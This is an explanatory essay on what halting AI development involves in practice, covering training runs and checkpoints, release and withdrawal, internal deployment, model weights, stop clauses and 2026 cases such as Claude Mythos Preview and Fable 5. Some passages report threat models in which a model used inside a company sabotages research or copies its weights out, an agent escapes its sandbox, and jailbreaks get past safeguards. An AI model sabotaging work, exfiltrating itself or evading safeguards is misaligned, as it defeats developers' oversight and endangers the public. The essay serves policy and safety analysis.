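# What halting AI development means in practice: training, release, internal use and model weights

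## Which separate acts could "halting AI development" require?

Halting AI development means stopping some or all of the work of building and using AI models, usually because somebody has judged the models too dangerous to continue. Companies have promised to halt under certain conditions, and legislators have drafted bills that would compel them to. It is less clear what a company would have to do, because the work consists of several activities that can stop separately. A developer can decide not to start a training run, or stop one partway. It can withhold a finished model from the public or withdraw it after release, and it can limit what its own staff do with the model. It can also lock up, freeze or delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company that does any one of these has in some sense halted, though it may be continuing everything else.

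### The stages of a model's life

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the strengths of these connections, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without having helped train it.

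Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes much of its development. The first and broadest stage was pretraining, in which a model learns mostly by predicting text and other data. Anthropic used material from the public web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A pretraining run is one continuous process on a large computing cluster, whose chips hold the current weights in memory. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights to storage, called a checkpoint, from which they can resume training, so even an unfinished model exists in several versions.

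Post-training came next. It turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training at the leading companies is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights toward whatever scored well. During RL, some machines use the weights to run the model and produce attempts while others compute the adjustments. Anthropic also kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, which are measures such as refusals and monitoring that lower the risk from a model. That version is another set of weights, and a thief would probably prefer it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger. An order that stopped only pretraining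 would therefore leave in place much of what now improves models.

After this the stages overlap. Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems, and on February 24 opened it to wide use by staff, which is internal deployment. The model was still in training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes from Anthropic's own account that staff used it widely during the later stages of its development. By then copies of the weights must also have been on servers for inference, the running of a model to produce answers or actions. Outside testers, including government bodies, evaluated the model too. Testers often reach a model over a network, in which case the weights stay where they are.

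On April 7 Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to the model for defensive cybersecurity work, but did not put it on general sale. Giving anyone outside the company access is external deployment, and it is a staged release if access starts with a few approved users and widens later. Customers of such a service send requests to servers owned by the developer or a cloud company and get text back, without ever holding the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward.

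The time between internal use and release varies widely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. Some models are kept internal for longer or never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

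### The Seoul pledge

Most leading companies have published a developer framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for, what they will do if they find them, and when they would hold a model back. The typical framework has capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a duty, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's duty is normally to add safeguards, including better security for the weights, with stopping as the fallback if those safeguards fall short.

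Many of these frameworks go back to a pledge that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Four more joined later. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no available mitigations could keep the risks below those thresholds.

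People soon paraphrased this as a halt, but in different ways. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcomed a commitment by companies to "halt their models" until they could make them safe. His version covers particular models and has an end point, whereas the headline of ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes a halt to AI development as a whole. The pledge itself does not contain the word "halt". Its only provision for bringing back a halted model is the general rule that companies continue developing and deploying only if they assess that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

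The signatories defined "frontier AI" and explained how a company might set a threshold, but they did not define "develop" or "deploy". Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model, tests it, and finds that it exceeds the threshold. More RL to make it better at hacking is surely development. RL to make it refuse hacking requests is harder to classify, since it also changes the weights and is presumably what the company would want to do next. If staff use the model to write code for its successor, that is also development, though arguably of a different model.

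"Deploy" is also hard to define. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define it as making a model available to a third party. That definition excludes a company's own use, which both laws deal with in a separate provision. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. Researchers who write about "internal deployment" use "deploy" more broadly, to include a company's own use of its model.

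Under a strict reading of the Seoul sentence, a company would stop training the model and switch it off for everyone. Under a loose reading, it could withhold the model from customers and start no further training to make it more capable, but let a thousand employees keep using it. Neither reading requires the company to delete anything. The signatories listed security for unreleased weights among their mitigations, but the sentence about extreme cases applies when mitigations have failed, and it leaves open what should then happen to the weights.

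In later practice, some companies set conditions for halting development or deployment, but not both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the twelve frameworks then in existence. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both. The other eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records, so they had no published conditions for halting either.

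### Which act blocks which harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that not all the danger comes from customers, so it matters which act a company chooses. Thieves can steal weights that the developer has never released. A model used inside the company, with access to its code and training systems, could pursue a goal of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. METR's staff think this could happen even during training. Employees could also misuse the model, and the acts that limit the model's own harmful actions inside the company would mostly limit this misuse too.

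A model that speeds up research also brings the next model sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Higher staff output does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of compressing two years of progress into one. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

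METR also compared how far the acts can be undone. Cutting off customers or ending internal use ends the risk from that use, but ending training does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. The table extends that comparison. It covers each act alone, for a single model whose weights the developer has not published.

| Act | Misuse by customers | Theft of weights | Harmful actions by the model inside the company | Faster development of its successor |
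|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting a training run | Blocked | Blocked: no weights exist | Blocked | Partly blocked: older models can still help |
| Stopping a run partway | Open: the last checkpoint can still go on sale | Open: checkpoints remain | Partly blocked: staff can still run a checkpoint | Partly blocked: a checkpoint can still help |
| Withholding release | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
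| Withdrawing a release (de-deployment) | Blocked from then on | Open | Open | Open |
| Restricting internal use | Open | Slightly reduced: fewer insiders have access | Reduced, as far as the restriction goes | Reduced, if the restriction covers research |
| Securing weights | Open | Reduced | Partly reduced: copying itself out is harder | Open |
| Freezing weights (keeping them unchanged) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
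| Deleting every copy | Blocked | Blocked, unless a thief already has one | Blocked | Partly blocked: data, code and know-how remain |

If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview even from its partners, no customer could have misused it, but the weights would still have been on Anthropic's machines. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing a model in internal use is no easier than stealing a released one and possibly harder, so the risk of theft might have fallen a little. Staff would have kept using the model as they had since February 24, with the same access to the company's systems. The model would also have kept helping to build its successor, perhaps faster, since chips that serve no customers are free for research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up research, for fear of helping competitors. A company trying to stay ahead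 might therefore withhold a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and to outsiders this would look the same as withholding it for safety.

Freezing comes out of the table looking useless, which is a little unfair. It closes none of the four routes, but it does prevent further training from making the model more dangerous along any of them. (Better tools, or more computing at the time of use, could still do so.)

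The value of an act also depends on its timing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt, distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, points out that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controls on training matter less and the effort has to shift to restricting how people run it.

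### What a stop clause must settle

A stop clause is the passage in a framework, law or proposal that sets out what must stop and when. Choosing which act to stop is only part of writing one, because a usable clause has to settle seven things.

1. The trigger, meaning the finding or event that starts the duty. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two models after a demonstration that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats this as a dispute about what evidence should be enough.
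2. The act. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was unusually definite: it would have required the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control.
3. The scope: which models, which users, which places. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.
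4. The exemptions, or the work that may go on. The moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would leave room for narrow AI in biology and medicine. When OpenAI paused some internal work on a model in August 2026, activities that met its stricter security controls were exempt, and development continued.
5. Who decides. Under the Seoul pledge each company assesses its own risks. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident.
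6. The duration, which may be a fixed period or may depend entirely on the restart condition.
7. The restart condition: what someone must show, and to whom, before work resumes. Anthropic restored worldwide access to the public version of its model on July 1, after training a classifier (a filter that screens requests or answers) to block the demonstrated method.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models mathematically how the trigger, duration and restart condition of a pause constrain one another. In the model, safety research during a pause lowers the hazard of the development that follows, and the aim is to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling c throughout. Let λ be the hazard that development would reach at some later date without a pause, and r the monthly rate at which pausing reduces it. After a pause of δ months, the hazard at that date is λe^(−rδ), so the pause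 must last at least ln(λ/c)/r months. If r is 0.1 and the hazard would otherwise peak at twice the ceiling, the minimum is about seven months; at four times the ceiling, it is about fourteen. If r differs between later dates, the date that needs the longest pause determines the minimum. The trigger must come before the hazard first passes the ceiling, because a pause cannot undo a breach. The pause must also end before the developer's lead runs out, and in some cases no pause can meet all these conditions.

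The numbers in such a model are guesses, and nobody can yet measure r. But existing rules seldom go far enough for the guess to matter. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that seven contained binding requirements to stop something. None of the forty fully explained when operation may resume.

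## What does it take to stop a training run, and what is left when it stops?

Engineers have a lot of practice stopping and resuming training runs because large runs often break down, though the legal conditions for resuming may be unclear. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a run on 100,000 chips at Meta. In the usual arrangement, one broken chip stops all the others, and the run restarts from the last checkpoint. A deliberate halt works the same way, except that nobody restarts the run.

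### How a run stops and restarts

A run advances in steps, which took about 20 seconds each on Meta's cluster. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. They then pool their gradients and adjust the weights. Every 100 steps, or roughly 33 minutes, they write a checkpoint to permanent storage.

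An engineer stops the run by cancelling the job. The current weights disappear from the chips' memory, leaving the last checkpoint, which is at most 33 minutes old. With a little notice, the engineer can save a new checkpoint first and lose nothing. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports saving checkpoints in under ten seconds for models of up to 40 billion weights, though Salpekar and colleagues mention a much larger model, with two trillion.

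Besides the weights, most of the data in a checkpoint is the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. A common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes how a checkpoint stores these averages alongside the weights. The checkpoint also records the run's position in the training data and the seeds of its random number generators, so that a resumed run neither skips nor repeats data. People can use the model or train it further without this extra data, as they do when they adapt a published model. The extra data lets the original run continue almost as if it had not stopped.

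Restarting takes longer than stopping. Engineers have to find working chips, which can take five minutes if the company has returned the whole cluster to a common pool. The chips then have to reconnect to one another (about 200 seconds for 98,000 of them) and load the checkpoint, and the first training step is slow. Salpekar and colleagues measured total restart times of up to ten minutes. If a run failed every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

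Their remedy is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model, so that when one group fails the others keep training. This raises the productive share to 80 percent. The groups can be in different buildings, in which case cutting power to one building would only slow the run, and anyone who wants to stop it has to cancel the job itself.

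### What a stop costs

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. The cluster costs $125,000 an hour, and an abrupt stop wastes at most that much because it loses no more than an hour of training. If the run stops after 54 days, the developer has spent $162 million on computing, and the last checkpoint preserves almost all of the training. Leaving the chips idle for the next two weeks would cost another $42 million.

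The price is an assumption, and every figure changes in proportion to it. The 54 days come from the Llama 3 run, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes large runs in general as lasting weeks or months. A cluster of 50,000 chips is now fairly small, since Salpekar and colleagues put recent runs at 100,000 to 200,000. The table repeats the calculation for 100,000 chips with Meta's interval between checkpoints.

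| | 50,000 chips, hourly checkpoints | 100,000 chips, checkpoints every 33 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Most that an abrupt stop can waste | $125,000 | $139,000 |
| Computing bought in 54 days | $162 million | $324 million |
| Two weeks with the chips idle | $42 million | $84 million |

The larger cluster would lose that same $139,000 every hour to ordinary breakdowns if they came every 18 minutes and each took ten minutes to repair. Stopping is therefore cheap, so a developer has little reason to hesitate over an emergency stop that might turn out to be a false alarm. The expense comes from waiting after the stop. The table doesn't include the time lost to competitors, which a developer probably fears more.

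After a halt, the developer still has what the $162 million paid for until it deletes every copy of the checkpoint, so a halt alone does not eliminate a dangerous model.

### Stopping a model that is already acting

During pretraining, a model runs no programs and contacts nobody, so when the chips stop, nothing is still running unless staff are separately using a checkpoint. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, a model that works as an agent might have to repair a program or book something on a website. It makes each attempt, called a rollout, inside a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems. An RL run can therefore involve perhaps thousands of sandboxes in which the model's commands take effect, in addition to the machines that adjust the weights and those that run the model.

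Stopping one part of a training run does not necessarily stop the others. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek routinely takes chips away from training jobs to keep its cluster busy. In its older system, an interruption killed the program that controlled the agent but left the sandbox intact, and engineers had to use a log of commands to match the two up again. Since its model DeepSeek-V4.1, the control program and the sandbox have both run outside the pool of interruptible chips, and both outlast the training job. This is convenient for DeepSeek because a long rollout survives an interruption, but it also means that somebody trying to halt the model cannot end the rollout just by canceling the training job. The agent cannot choose a new action unless some server is still running the model, but a program it has already started may keep going.

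Resuming is also harder than with pretraining. According to *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system must save the sandbox's files, its running programs and the text the model has seen so far, all at the same point between two actions. A mismatch can change what the training example means. For example, a model might look for a file it created earlier that the recovery lost, and receive a low score for a sensible action. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) captures even the memory of an open web browser, and can start several independent branches from one saved environment. But it has to close existing network connections when it restores a sandbox, and its tests cannot guarantee an identical continuation when outside services are involved. If an agent has got out of its sandbox and changed something on somebody else's server, restoring a checkpoint will not undo that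 change.

Read literally, "stop training" means making no further changes to the weights. That is enough in pretraining. In RL, a developer could switch off the weight updates and still leave the agents running, even though their actions may be the reason for the stop. OpenAI stopped more than weight updates in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused RL on its latest models for two weeks and separately paused inference for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

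### Crossing a line between two tests

A developer that has promised to stop at a capability threshold also has to notice when a model reaches it. The training program continuously reports how well the model predicts text, but nobody can tell from that number whether the model could help make a biological weapon. To test for this, developers need a version of the model that does not refuse, good tools to run it with, and often outside experts. Testing every checkpoint this way would take too long, so developers test only a few. If a model is below the threshold at one test and above it at the next, the developer has kept training it, and perhaps using it, after it crossed the threshold.

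For a time Anthropic limited the gap with a numerical rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and other improvements in getting results from a model. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. A fourfold increase is an improvement in performance as large as the one that would come from training the older model with four times as much computation. The two factors roughly multiply, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms would have been enough to trigger the assessment.

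A lot of training can happen before computation increases fourfold. On a cluster of constant size, a 54-day run has done a quarter of its computation after 13.5 days. If the developer makes its full assessment then, and the algorithms stay the same, the next one isn't due until the run ends 40 days later. Anthropic also aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of the trigger, and the rule did not require training to pause in the meantime. The decision on the day-13.5 checkpoint might come on day 44, when the model has had more than three times as much training. To allow for this, Anthropic's testers had to make an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could choose to test again after a smaller increase.

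Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a risk report every three to six months, and its rules for those reports contain no fourfold trigger. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misaligned behavior or from automating research, than the models it has already analyzed publicly. The model may have reached that level of risk some time before the determination. These deadlines apply to reporting rather than testing, and they don't cover a model still in training that nobody uses yet.

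OpenAI sets no fixed interval for testing models during development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests before a covered deployment. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, adds only that assessment may take place throughout a model's life. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

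Companies that follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout development, and a full assessment at least before putting a model on the market. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which may be based on time, training computation, stage of development or several other measures, and only has to describe and justify them. The Code therefore guarantees tests during a run but sets no maximum interval between them.

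Scheduling assessments every six months, rather than after each fourfold increase in effective compute, matters more if progress speeds up. As an example of a normal year, Anthropic supposes three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes nine times the effective compute. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, which is below the old fourfold limit. If AI doubled the pace of research, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, and the old rule would have required a full assessment after less than four months. A calendar is easier for outsiders to check and does not depend on a measure that Anthropic called "fairly new", but someone has to shorten the interval by hand as progress accelerates.

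Frequent testing cannot fully solve the problem, because a test can also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to use the same model. A cautious developer would therefore set its stopping point below the level it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover the progress expected before the next test, the training that continues during testing, and any abilities the testers miss.

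### Progress without the stopped run

Suppose a developer does all this, catches its model in time and cancels the run. It now has 50,000 chips and a research staff free for other work, along with a set of checkpoints. What could it do with them and still keep its promise?

When a company stops a run, it can give the chips to another one, as scheduling software like DeepSeek's already does. This avoids the $42 million cost of leaving them idle, so a promise to stop one particular run is much cheaper to keep than it sounds, and also achieves less. There can be good reasons to keep the chips training. While its largest planned RL run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI continued training on a smaller scale, partly to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behavior. But anyone who reads that a company has stopped "training" a model will want to know what the chips are being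 used for instead.

The developer could also go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the model failed its test on day 54 but the developer had found the day 49 checkpoint acceptable, it could change the data mixture and train from there for another five days, which costs $15 million in the illustration. The new branch might end up about as capable as the old one, under a different name. It might also be an improvement, if the developer has removed the data that taught the model something dangerous, so a clause prohibiting all branching would rule out one of the more sensible ways to fix a model. If the clause instead covers any run expected to pass the threshold, whatever its starting point, nobody has to decide whether the branch is "the same" run.

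A limit on the size of a run would encourage developers to do several smaller ones. Ten models trained on 5,000 chips each would not match one trained on 50,000, but one of them could specialize in hacking, and the others could test ideas that make the next large run more efficient. If computing power stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, effective compute would still quadruple in about 15 months. The example assumes that algorithms would keep improving at full speed without larger runs, which is doubtful. It can also be unclear what counts as one run. Each group of chips in Meta's system has its own complete copy of the model, and the groups form a single run only because they exchange gradients at every step.

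Fine-tuning doesn't require a large training run. Companies do it often, and repeating every test each time would be tedious, so OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. That is reasonable for a single update, but a series of updates can add up to a significant increase even if each one looks too small to matter. Anthropic's old six-month clock was a crude answer to this problem, because it ran whether or not anyone had noticed an improvement.

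Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights do not change, so a developer can distill a model that it has stopped training or whose weights it has frozen. It needs only permission to run the teacher and to train another model. The student starts from different weights and may be much smaller, which makes it cheaper to run and, if it leaks, easier for others to use. A student that only imitates its teacher will usually remain somewhat worse. But the developer can have the teacher attempt each problem many times, keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train the student on those. The student may then solve on its first attempt problems that the teacher solved only occasionally. A drafter would do well to state explicitly whether a student counts as a "derivative" of its teacher, the term used in California's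 vetoed SB 1047. To prevent distillation, a clause has to restrict either the use of the teacher's outputs as training data or the use of the teacher itself.

Finally, a model can become more useful without any more training. Engineers can give it better tools, better instructions or a program that divides a long task into parts. They can also spend more on inference, letting it reason for longer or try more often. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, and software can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, or 64 percent for 20 attempts and 95 percent for 60. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so the true gain would be smaller, and it may be much smaller where nobody can check the answers automatically. But success at hacking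 is easy to check, and canceling a training run frees many chips for making attempts.

Developers' own statements show more clearly that these routes improve models than by how much. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that one reason for automated testing is that the company can now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". This fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found about the sources of recent gains. Anthropic had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, so it counted them in months, and it described their future effects as very difficult to estimate. A developer that stops its large runs therefore cannot say precisely how much progress it has given up. It seems likely to lose much less than all of it, at least for the first months, while the existing model still has unused potential.

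The same uncertainty applies to a model that was below a threshold when its training stopped. With better tools, it may pass the threshold a year later even though nobody has changed its weights. Anthropic's former rule allowed for this by covering existing models as well as new ones, so six months of improvements in tools and prompting were enough to require a full assessment.

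## What does withholding or withdrawing a release prevent?

A developer that has stopped training a model could still sell it. The developer can keep the model from outsiders by never releasing it or, if it is already in use, by withdrawing it. Both decisions mainly protect against misuse by customers. How well they work depends on the form of release, because a company can shut down a service on its own servers but cannot take back files that others have downloaded.

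### Undoing a release

Most people reach a model through a hosted product, such as a chat website. Programming access lets a customer's software send requests to the model, often on behalf of the customer's own users. A developer can end both kinds of access within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the US government's order to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. Anthropic was removing access for everyone the same day, although it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. After the government lifted the order on June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised to restore the model on the company's own services the next day, but on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only "as quickly as possible".

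In a staged release, the developer keeps an allowlist of approved customers and can remove one without affecting the others. Access for partners and governments usually works the same way, but the model may run in someone else's data center. Anthropic announced on November 30 in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified security teams in the US public sector can now use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud for government customers. Ending that access presumably requires Amazon's cooperation. If a partner has its own copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on the partner to delete it.

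Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. The developer can take down its download page, and a court could perhaps order large hosting sites to do the same. But anyone who already has the file can keep running it, copy it for others and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) calls the restrictions it proposes for hosted models "largely unenforceable" for open ones. It also describes a hypothetical case in which attackers use one company's leaked model to devise ways past the filters on another company's stronger hosted model, and the second company has to withdraw its model.

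| Form of release | Who can end it | How fast | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | The developer | Hours | Answers that users have saved |
| Programming access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Hours | Saved answers, and customers' software that no longer works |
| Staged release to approved users | The developer, for one customer or all | Hours | Saved answers, in fewer hands |
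| Partner or government access | Whoever runs the servers | Hours if the developer runs them; otherwise it depends on the partner | Saved answers, possibly a copy of the weights |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody | Never | Every copy |

Withdrawing a model achieves less than withholding it, mainly because customers keep the answers they have saved. A customer who has used the model to write a working attack program still has the program after the service ends, and one who has collected enough answers can train a student model on them.

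### Corrections short of withdrawal

Withdrawal is a drastic response to a problem that may involve one user or topic. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that developers prepare smaller responses in advance, which they called deployment corrections. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where companies plan how to handle a break-in before one happens. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers and users to find ways of making a released model more capable.

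The mildest corrections apply to particular users. A developer can block known offenders or, more strictly, block everyone who is not on an allowlist. It can also cap requests per hour, filter out answers that contain malware or the genetic sequence of a virus, or stop letting customers fine-tune the model. To restrict what the model is used for, the developer can forbid high-stakes applications, disconnect the model from web browsing and other tools, or replace the general model with a narrower version.

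Shutdown is the most extreme option and covers several acts. The developer can pull the model from the market, along with older versions that may have the same flaw. It can cut power to the servers or destroy the model. It can also bar any new deployment until an independent reviewer approves, a kind of restart condition that most stop clauses lack.

A hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections* combines several of these measures. A company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users discover that the model can now run unattended for long periods. Somebody uses it to try to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts that limit some months later, after tracing the attackers. *Deployment corrections* leaves the choice between automatic and manual triggers open, because some failures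 may happen too fast for people to meet and decide on a response. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the corrections as a spectrum, and notes that a developer needs continuous logging and preset thresholds to use them.

A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer customers have relied on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anybody had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products, especially if customers could switch to a less careful competitor. They recommended arranging fallbacks for customers ahead of time.

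Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier, trained in response to a finding by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The classifier blocks this technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

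It is less clear what the correction prevented. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, so a user may get much the same answer from it unless its safeguards refuse the request. Anthropic maintained that the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work. If so, there was little danger to remove. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had seen something worse. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could obtain it. With an agreed scale,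 a minor jailbreak might lead to a new filter instead of a recall.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic described a finished model but declined to sell it to the public. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could name only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI acted in 2019 out of general caution about a model it did not fully understand, whereas Anthropic had a specific finding.

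Over a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic concluded that general access could help attackers as much as defenders.

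It therefore gave the model to eleven launch partners: seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security software companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

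Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for decisions about holding back models, but it stated in a footnote that the policy had not required its most prominent decision of this kind. The company judged the catastrophic risks that the policy covers to be low, and thought that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if the model were generally available, though with substantial uncertainty.

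Anthropic was already using the model heavily inside the company. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, lists uses in coding, data generation, research, model training, security and work on safeguards. The model often acted as an autonomous agent, in some settings without frequent human involvement, but it had no permission to manage access controls.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gotten past the allowlist on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they had not used it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating an outside vendor's environment. The users had not stolen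 the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it identified them.

The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more companies as partners, partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A spokesperson responded, "Compute is not a constraint", in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By June 2, Anthropic had worked with the government on an expansion that added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

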